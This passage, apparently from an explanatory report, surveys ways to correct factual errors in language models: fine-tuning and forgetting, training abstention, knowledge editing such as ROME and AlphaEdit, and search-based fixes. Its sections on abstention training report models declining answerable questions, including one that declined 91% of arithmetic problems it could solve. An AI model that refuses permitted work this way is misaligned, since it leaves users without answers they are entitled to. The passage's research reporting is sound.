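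With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. The second penalty worked about as well when it covered only the 76 tokens to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, but it had no effect with 76 random tokens. Methods that keep the weights close to their old values did much worse, with accuracy on the held-out facts reaching 83% at best.

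The other remedy is to freeze some of the weights. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
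| All weights, known facts only | none in the set | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevents forgetting because it keeps the model from learning new facts. That makes it useless for correcting facts, but it could work for an update meant to change only tone or length, like the October revision of GPT-6 Luna. According to an appendix to the paper, training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting. This contradicts the paper's figures, so a developer would want to check whether the method prevents forgetting before relying on it.

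Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. But with standard fine-tuning, accuracy ended only 2.6 points below where it had started, a loss of about six answers on a test of just 229 questions. Forgetting seems to be a smaller problem in ordinary fine-tuning than in experiments designed to produce it.

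Leaving out new facts also has a side effect. When the researchers trained only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from around 16% to about 5%, apparently because the training made them harder to retrieve.

### Building examples of "I don't know"

A developer can train the model to say that it doesn't know Ellingvik's birthday instead of teaching it the date. Gekhman and colleagues tried this approach with a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers, replacing those answers with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, wrong answers fell from 57% of all test questions to 22%, and right answers from 43% to 36%. Training past that point no longer did much damage, because the model had no new facts to learn.

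Examples that train a model to say "I don't know" have to match what that model can answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by having the model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they made "I don't know" the correct answer. The labels go out of date as training changes what the model can answer, and a set built for one model may be wrong for another.

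Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. In the method that Wei and colleagues propose, the model answers each question several times and a second language model grades the answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. The software then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

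Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives three wrong dates for Ellingvik and says "I don't know" once. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstention has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong date has an advantage of about −0.6. If the model gives Bach's birthday correctly three times and abstains once, the abstention has an advantage of about −1.7. In general, training makes abstention more likely when the model's wrong answers to a question outnumber its right ones.

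Ordinary two-way scoring takes away a point for anything but a right answer, so all four answers about Ellingvik get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Three-way scoring is also limited, because it can reinforce an abstention only when the model happens to produce one.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it answered factual questions from the CRAG dataset without access to documents. The researchers trained the model on other questions from the same dataset.

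| Training | Wrong | Right | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| Examples with correct answers | 71.1% | 28.9% | 0% |
| Examples, some with "I don't know" | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way scoring | 57.2% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way scoring | 16.3% | 38.7% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers, the obvious remedy, gave the worst result. The model stopped abstaining, gave far more wrong answers and even got fewer questions right. Three-way scoring removed about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost between one and two right ones.

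In a version of the test where the model could consult documents, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to half a point removed another 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 6.1 right ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that this reward controls the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones, and that larger models lose less accuracy when the reward is moderate.

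Training a model to abstain can make it abstain far too often. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen early in training under fixed three-way scoring. Once every answer to a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so training no longer pushes the model to answer. Poor grading can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest.

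*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. The reward is 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts the model got right before this training, minus a penalty that can grow when the model abstains too often. Before the penalty, when p = 0.8, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average, while abstaining earns 0.9 when p = 0.1. This encourages the model to keep answering questions it usually got right, but p is again measured before the training.

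### How training for reasoning reduces abstention

Developers use reinforcement learning far more to make models better at mathematics and programming than to train them to say they do not know. The usual reward, like most benchmarks, gives no credit for that answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of reinforcement finetuning on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, then gave them problems with no answer, most of which lacked necessary information. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. In one test set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

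The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the same test set. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model, which had declined none of the unanswerable problems, now declined only 4% of them, and it still lost 10 points on the competition problems. The competition test has 40 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

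Larger models show the same tendency. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning training made models with 32 and 70 billion weights more accurate but worse at abstaining than the versions they were built from. Letting the 32-billion-weight model reason for longer increased both effects. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) reported that newer reasoning models still often failed to abstain, even though they wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

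*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when they go on to answer both. If models can already make this distinction, training them to abstain only has to connect that ability to what they write. That would help explain why a tenth of the training set can be enough.

### Unfamiliar topics and larger models

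Abstention learned on one set of questions carries over fairly well to similar sets. Wei and colleagues tested the Llama model they had trained on CRAG on three other sets of factual questions. On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, its wrong answers fell from 49% to 31% and its right answers stayed at 44%, but the same training reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's right answers on that set from 28% to 24%.

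Before either kind of training, the Llama model got 83% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K right. After reinforcement learning with three-way scoring, it got 85% right. After fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" in response to factual questions, it got 2% right and declined 91%, including many it could solve before.

That result casts some doubt on the most impressive transfer in the study by Shi and colleagues. After training on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are. But the researchers tested accuracy only on mathematics, so they could not tell whether the model had also begun to decline factual questions that it could answer. Unlike those unanswerable questions, the question of Ellingvik's birthday has an answer, and nothing in its wording suggests that the model doesn't know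 it.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, where forgetting was somewhat milder (11 to 12 points), but they did not test larger models. The original finding about unknown facts comes from a single commercial model, although Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta took such findings into account when it fine-tuned Llama 3.

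The gains from training models to abstain seem to shrink as models grow. On CRAG with documents available, three-way scoring cut wrong answers from 45% to 22% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but only from 27% to 18% for a Qwen model with 32 billion. The largest model that Wei and colleagues trained, Llama 3.3 70B, gave wrong answers to 21% of questions on average across the four test sets, compared with 28% for GPT-5. It did this by declining 28% of the questions, about four times as many as GPT-5. It answered 51% correctly, while GPT-5 answered 65% correctly.

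## Editing one fact inside a model

If a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for Marta Ellingvik, the most direct repair is knowledge editing, which changes the date where the model stores it. Changing only that fact would be useful because fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it forget old ones.

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly to find out how models store facts. In their standard example, they change the location a model gives for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. They inserted false facts because a model is unlikely to have learned them before the edit.

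### How ROME moves the Space Needle

The researchers first looked for the part of the model that recalls the fact. As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. In a procedure called causal tracing, they ran the model three times on the words "The Space Needle is in downtown". They saved all the hidden states from the first run, a normal one in which the model predicted "Seattle". In the second run, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state had helped the model recall the fact.

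Meng and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. They concluded that these layers retrieve the model's stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of the name.

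ROME treats one weight matrix in such a layer as a store of keys and values. For the Space Needle, the key is the list of numbers that enters the matrix at the end of the name and identifies the tower. The value is the list that comes out, which carries what the model recalls about the tower, including that it is in Seattle.

To get a reliable key, ROME averages over about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a new value that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. Up to this point the weights are unchanged. The last step writes the new value into the matrix:

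Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the old matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is the Space Needle's key.
- v\* is the new value, the one that leads to "Paris". Wk\* is the old value, the one that leads to "Seattle".
- C records which patterns are common among keys in general, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, plays down those patterns, so the edit responds mainly to what is distinctive about the Space Needle.
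- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The added part is "rank-one", meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this regular structure can help identify which layer somebody edited.

When the model next reads "Space Needle", the key k\* enters the edited matrix. The old matrix contributes Wk\*, the added part contributes v\* − Wk\*, and the sum is v\*, so the model answers "Paris". For any other key k, the output shifts by the same difference times a fraction:

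(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

This fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is 0.1 for Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle, the market's value moves a tenth as far, probably too little for the model to place the market in Paris. Overlap also explains why fine-tuning on invented places can disrupt a model's knowledge of Milan. But a question about the Space Needle's height or architect uses nearly the same key as one about its location, so the edit also changes the layer's output for those questions.

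Meng and colleagues made 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact.

| Test on GPT-J | Unedited | Fine-tuned | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer likelier than old | 16.3% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Same, with the prompt reworded | 18.6% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| Similar subjects keep their answer | 83.0% | 10.3% | 78.9% |

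Fine-tuning taught the model the new answer but also spread it to most of the similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided this.

A model edited with ROME can still make up new claims. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They warn that an edited model will generate further claims that are plausible but probably false. An edit also works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

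Researchers dispute whether tracing identifies the best place to edit. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best around layer 18, close to the layers tracing had picked out, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between locating facts and editing them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same rank-one change to Mamba, whose internal design differs from GPT's, so the method is not tied to one kind of model.

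### Four tests of an edit

Suppose parish records show that Ellingvik was born on 9 May 1949, and an engineer edits the model to match. Researchers would test the edit in four ways:

- Efficacy: the new answer appears. The model gives 9 May 1949 when someone asks when Ellingvik was born.
- Generalization: the answer survives rewording. "What is Ellingvik's date of birth?" gets the same reply.
- Locality: unrelated facts stay put, such as Bach's birthday and the instrument Ellingvik plays.
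- Portability: consequences follow. The model says that Ellingvik was 50 at the start of 2000.

ROME's original evaluation covered versions of the first three tests. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on the fourth. If an engineer edits the fact in a model that identifies the British prime minister, replacing Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak, the model's answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty.

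Each test question required two to four linked facts, all of which GPT-J could recall individually. One set of questions was based on invented changes to facts. The other, with 1,868 cases, was based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government. The scoring was generous, since the model only had to answer one of three wordings of a question correctly.

On the real changes, ROME passed the first test every time. But GPT-J's accuracy on the linked questions fell from 34.3% before the edits, judged by the old facts, to 0.3% afterwards, judged by the new ones. On the invented changes, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 7.4%. Prompting the edited model to work step by step raised its score on the real changes to 11.3%, still far below the 46.8% it scored with such prompts before the edits. Writing out the prime minister's name evidently helps, because the model can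 then look up that person's spouse as a separate fact.

Training a model on separate facts causes similar problems. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model trained on two invented facts, that Britain's head of state is Sebastian I and its head of government is Eleanor Sterling. When asked who leads the government of the country where Sebastian I is head of state, the model began to discuss the leader of a Spanish political party. The question also reverses the first fact, since it gives the person and the model must work out the country.

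Zhong and colleagues got much better results without changing the model's weights. Their method, MeLLo, stores the changed facts as sentences in a searchable list, has the model break a question into steps, and checks each step against the list. With all 1,868 real changes in the list, GPT-3.5 answered 85.5% of the linked questions correctly. GPT-J answered 30.7% correctly, compared with 4.6% under the best method that changed its weights.

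### Editing errors the models really made

Most early tests did not check whether the model was wrong before the edit. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common test sets before any editing. High scores after editing were therefore weaker evidence that the edits had corrected errors than they seemed.

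The HalluEditBench benchmark uses only errors that the models actually made. The researchers turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions with a single right answer and put them to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model got more than 12,000 questions wrong. The researchers sampled about 2,000 of these errors per model and tried to correct them with seven methods. By design, the models scored 0% on the first test before editing, so any later success was a real correction.

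One form of fine-tuning that had scored nearly 100% on the older test sets corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that can make thousands of edits at once, showed a similar drop. The two methods that generally corrected the most errors leave the original weights unchanged. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, while GRACE keeps a separate table of corrections and adjusts the model's internal states when a question matches an entry.

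GRACE passed the first test but did badly on the second, leaving the models worse at answering reworded questions than they had been without editing. Only in-context editing clearly helped with reworded questions, and it helped slightly, if at all, with questions about the edited fact's consequences. Most of the other methods lowered scores on questions about consequences. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may memorize the answers to some linked questions directly. For example, if a model has stored Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, changing the prime minister does not change that answer.

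The locality results are worse than ROME's original ones. On Llama 3 and Mistral, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of the answers to supposedly unrelated questions unchanged. Much of the gap is probably due to the choice of questions. Meng and colleagues asked about other subjects, such as other places in the same city, while Huang and colleagues asked about the same subject, for instance who runs OpenAI after editing the name of its chief scientist. ROME uses the same key for both OpenAI questions. Every changed answer lowers the score, even one that changes from wrong to right, so the score somewhat overstates the harm.

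HalluEditBench also tested the edits by telling the edited models, for up to ten turns, that their answer was wrong. On Llama 3 and Mistral, edits by ROME and MEMIT, which change the model's weights, held up well, while edits by GRACE and in-context editing failed easily. This is the paper's best argument for changing the weights, though on Llama 2 no method's edits held up.

### "Her mother language is not"

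An edit could pass the first two tests without the model treating the new fact as true. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that this usually happens. In their main example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something else.

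The study tested nine methods on two models, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after MEMIT edited it.

| Dataset | After "is" | After "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

The researchers also edited the model with negated sentences, such as one stating that Darrieux's mother language is not English. After MEMIT's edits, the model gave the rejected answer (in this case, English) to the plain question about 80% of the time on three of the four datasets. They conclude that the edit mainly ties the name to the new word, and that the words in between have little effect. They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which tiny, meaningless changes to an input cause a program to give the wrong output.

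The claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the new answer after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time, depending on the method. Unedited models may also mishandle "not", for example by completing "is not" with "French", and the main results don't show how often this happens.

In the other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer 93.4% of the time on Multi-CounterFact but judged the matching statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the old fact may still have influenced many of the judgments. A user who asks "Was Ellingvik born in 1949?" could therefore get "no" from a model that gives 1949 when asked for the year.

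### Thousands of edits

A popular chatbot makes far more than one error. Each edit adds another matrix to the original weights:

W = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + ΔW₃ + …

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, measured how editing changes the edited matrix in Llama 3 8B. With ROME and MEMIT, the matrix's overall size grew substantially, as did its condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that it stretches its inputs. Both changes are associated with failed edits and a decline in the model's other abilities.

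The most successful response to this problem so far is AlphaEdit, which introduced null-space editing. It collects the keys of many facts that should stay the same and allows only changes that have almost no effect on those facts. In terms of ROME's formula, this makes the overlap fraction close to zero for every fact in the collection, but facts outside the collection don't have this protection.

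*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rates of MEMIT and AlphaEdit on ZsRE, a set of questions and answers, as the number of edits grows.

| Model and method | 100 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 86% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93% | 84% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 90% |

AlphaEdit's 84% success rate on Llama 2 after ten thousand edits is one of the strongest results in favour of editing, since so many corrections would cover a large number of complaints. On GPT-J, however, the older MEMIT did better. Success here only means that the new answer appeared, and a model edited with AlphaEdit's null-space method can still ignore the meaning of the prompt. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 edited this way gave the new answer even after "is not" 73% of the time on Multi-CounterFact.

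Xu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit slows the distortion of the matrix but doesn't prevent it when there are many edits. Their alternative, called MOSE, multiplies the matrix by a rotation R instead of adding to it:

W′ = RW, with RᵀR = I

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. A rotation changes the direction of a list of numbers but not its length, so the edited matrix keeps exactly the same size and condition number after any number of edits. The researchers report that the method edits 12.08% better than existing ones and retains 95.73% of the model's general abilities.

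A rotation can preserve the length of every value and still change what the model recalls, so the edit may still damage unrelated facts. To limit this damage, MOSE searches for a rotation that moves the values of a sample of other facts as little as possible.

### Whether edits survive later training

Developers often fine-tune a model after its first release, so an edit has to last through that too. Cheng and colleagues, who first posted their study in November 2025, tested this in 254 configurations of models, editing methods and training, using fine-tuning data unrelated to the edited facts. The table gives the success rates for 1,000 edits on ZsRE before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

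| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

GPT-J kept nearly all of its edits after full fine-tuning, while Llama 2 lost most of them. The row for MEMIT on Llama 2 may be wrong, because the paper prints exactly the same figures for another dataset, which looks like a copying error. But the same pattern appears with 100 and 10,000 edits, so the general finding doesn't depend on that row.

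AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit's main strength is that it writes new facts into directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this also makes the edits fade, because later training can overwrite those directions without making the model worse at the training task.

Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers, presumably because an edit relies on earlier layers to produce the right key and on later layers to use the new value. This helps anyone who wants to remove malicious edits from a downloaded model, but a developer who edited Ellingvik's birthday would have to check it again after every round of fine-tuning. If the next version came from a new pretraining run, it would not contain the edit.

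### Editing against invented software packages

Editing can also target a whole class of errors. When programmers ask language models which software packages to use, the models sometimes name packages that don't exist. This is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under one of those names, and programmers may then install it.

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (July 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce how often three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights named Python packages that don't exist. For each model, they selected prompts on which at least three of five answers contained an invented package. They used 50 of these prompts at a time to edit the model and kept at least 409 others for testing.

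The BOUND method first finds the five weight matrices that most affect whether the model prefers invented package names to real ones. It then adds a small LoRA adapter to each and trains the adapters to make real packages more likely and invented ones less likely, while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. This is closer to very selective fine-tuning than to ROME, since it doesn't insert any particular fact.

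The table shows the results on prompts that the researchers had not used for editing, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Answers with an invented package | Invented share of packages named | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 44.2% | 80.5% |
| ROME | 31.8% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| MEMIT | 77.4% | 41.4% | 80.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.8% | 27.5% | 78.9% |
| BOUND | 31.1% | 15.3% | 82.3% |

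ROME and BOUND did equally well at limiting the share of answers with an invented package, but ROME did so mostly by stopping the models from recommending packages. After its edits, only about 1% of Llama 3.1's answers named a real package. ROME was not designed for this task, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

The improvement from BOUND partly carried over to related tasks. When the models wrote installation commands, the share of packages they invented fell from 33% to 22%. When they wrote whole programs, it fell only from 26% to 23%. Scores on a standard test of general programming ability changed by less than 2 percentage points in most cases.

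These are the best results for using editing to reduce a class of errors, because most of the improvement appeared on prompts the method had never seen. But almost a third of the answers to these difficult prompts still included an invented package name. The test also counts any package that exists as "real", even if it is useless for the job. An output filter that looks up every name in the public package registry would catch the remaining invented names more reliably. But once an attacker registers one of those names, it passes the check, and a model that rarely suggests it is safer.

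### Use in products

None of these studies names a developer that uses knowledge editing in a deployed product. Cheng and colleagues refer to the "widespread adoption" of editing and fine-tuning, but their industry examples, such as services on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, are all of fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues say ROME is "not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training". Most of the experiments used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, much smaller than the models behind the main chatbots. Outsiders can't edit a commercial model whose weights are secret.

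A method like ROME would best suit a developer that has to correct one fact about one person, as some legal complaints demand. But the developer would have to test the edited model with reworded questions, questions about other facts concerning the same person, and questions that depend on the new fact, then repeat the tests after each round of training. Putting the correct fact in the prompt did better on most of the tests in HalluEditBench, and the developer can undo it by deleting a sentence.

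## Facts that change after training: search as the correction

Before correcting a fact by editing the model or adding to the prompt, a developer has to find out that the fact has changed. For prime ministers, tax rates and voting deadlines, that would mean following news from around the world. A chatbot with search looks the fact up when a user asks about it, so a correction can reach users soon after it appears on a web page.

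### Why a model's knowledge stops at a date

Training and testing take months after the developer collects the text, so a model is already out of date at release and falls further behind every day.

The knowledge cutoff is gradual, even though it is given as a single date. People go on writing about an event long after it happens, so the training text contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. If a benefit rate changed two months before the cutoff, the text may include hundreds of pages with the old rate and a handful with the new one, and the model will probably give the old rate.

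The weights also don't reliably record when a statement stopped being true. Keir Starmer was Britain's prime minister from July 2024 to July 2026, and a model trained on text from those years will keep assigning his name a high probability. The developer can put today's date in the system prompt, which indicates that the answer may be outdated but doesn't supply his successor's name.

### From the question to the answer

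A chatbot with search can go wrong in deciding whether to search, writing the query, choosing the pages or reading them.

In many chatbots, the model decides whether to search. It writes a search request instead of an answer, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. If it writes no request, the answer comes from its weights alone. This is a particular problem for outdated facts, because the strongest reason to search is low confidence, and a model may assign a very high probability to the name of a prime minister who has left office. A developer can train the model to search whenever a fact might have changed, but this makes answers slower and more expensive.

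The model also has to turn the question into search terms. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* describes an October 2026 preprint by researchers in Singapore and China. They recorded the searches behind ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. In the runs where they could see the searches, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the exact wording of the question. When the question was in Chinese, both models searched only in English in more than two thirds of those runs.

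Rewriting a question before searching often helps, since people rarely phrase questions the way web pages phrase answers. But the rewrite can drop a condition, so someone who asks about the voting rules in Northern Ireland may get an answer based on a search for the rules in the UK, and someone who asks in Chinese about a local regulation may get one based on foreign pages.

The search can then return bad sources. Suppose a local newspaper has printed the birthday of Marta Ellingvik, the invented organist, using the date in the parish register. A fan page gives the date that a chatbot made up. Search may find either page. Even from the right page, the model can take the wrong date, such as the day of Ellingvik's baptism.

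If each of the four steps independently succeeds 97% of the time, all four succeed only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The actual rate of correct answers may be higher, because a model that already has the right answer in its weights can sometimes ignore a bad page.

### Glue on pizza

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's search results. In May 2024 Google announced that it was bringing them to everyone in the United States. Within weeks people were sharing overviews that recommended glue as a pizza ingredient, described rocks as edible and called smoking during pregnancy healthy, PYMNTS reported in *Google Scrambles to Fix AI After 'Glue on Pizza' Glitch*.

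The glue advice came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. The system found a page that matched the question, and the model repeated the joke as advice. A later knowledge cutoff would not have prevented the error.

Google first removed overviews for certain queries. This works like an output filter and leaves the same mistake possible for any query that nobody has reported. In *AI Overviews: About last week*, Google acknowledged some "odd and erroneous overviews" but said people had also shared a very large number of faked screenshots. It listed broader changes to detect nonsensical questions better, use less satire and humor, rely less on users' posts where they could give misleading advice, and show fewer overviews for questions where overviews had not proved helpful. These changes affect when an overview appears or which pages it draws on, so they could reduce a class of errors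 without changing the model's weights.

They did not immediately remove the best-known example. On 12 June, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation. By then, there were also many news articles about the joke that contained the words "glue" and "pizza", and a search system could retrieve those too. Roytburg compares the problem to a prank from the 2000s, when a search for "miserable failure" brought up George W. Bush's official biography. The prank was easier to see through, because users got a link to the White House website rather than a sentence calling Bush a miserable failure.

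Later tests of AI Overviews found faults that were more ordinary. Which?, a British consumer organization, tested them alongside chatbots on everyday questions about money, law, health and travel. AI Overviews scored 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%, according to TechRound. The testers also judged the quality of the advice, so the scores are not the percentage of answers that were true. Which? found that AI Overviews did better than Gemini, also a Google product, on legal and health questions and worse on money and consumer rights.

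When Which? asked how to calculate capital gains tax, AI Overviews and Copilot both quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. Filters against jokes and nonsense would not exclude a page of old tax advice, which may well have been accurate when somebody wrote it.

Google has said that 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month, and Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites this figure as a reason for independent testing. An error seen by one in a thousand of those users would reach 2.5 million people a month.

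### Five chatbots and 22 questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its staff then graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

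Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, calls the overall picture "mixed". The chatbots gave reliable, accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Putting 22 questions to five chatbots over 70 days produced up to 7,700 answers, so individual examples of how the chatbots can fail don't establish how often they do.

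One question asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the answers were right. On 4 August, however, Gemini gave 12,210, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. Full Fact worked out where the number came from:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The first number is the total for the year up to and including 1 August, and the second is the number of arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result covers January to June plus 1 August. To get the half-year figure, Gemini should have started from the total on 31 July or also subtracted the arrivals on 1 August.

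Gemini had evidently found current data through search or some other live source, because the total was only three days old. The error arose afterwards, when it calculated a figure instead of quoting the official one. The error was probably small. If 1 August had about 75 arrivals, the daily average for July, the answer was about 0.6% too high. A grader that allowed a margin of 1% would have passed the answer. But a reader would not have found 12,210 in the official statistics, and the same mistake would produce a larger percentage error with a busier day or a shorter period.

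DeepSeek's mistake about the prime minister was far more obvious. On 15 September it answered that Starmer still held the office, but Andy Burnham had replaced him eight weeks earlier, on 20 July, according to Full Fact's *Andy Burnham makes incorrect claim about Robert Jenrick’s small boats record*. Almost any recent page about British politics would have corrected the error. Most likely DeepSeek either did not search or relied on its training text over what it found, but the answer alone doesn't show which.

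Chatbots were making the same kind of error a year earlier. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. DW, the German broadcaster, got one answer naming Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, and another naming Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. According to Popular Information, journalists across all the broadcasters found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Those rates can't be compared with Full Fact's results, because the questions, graders and chatbots were different.

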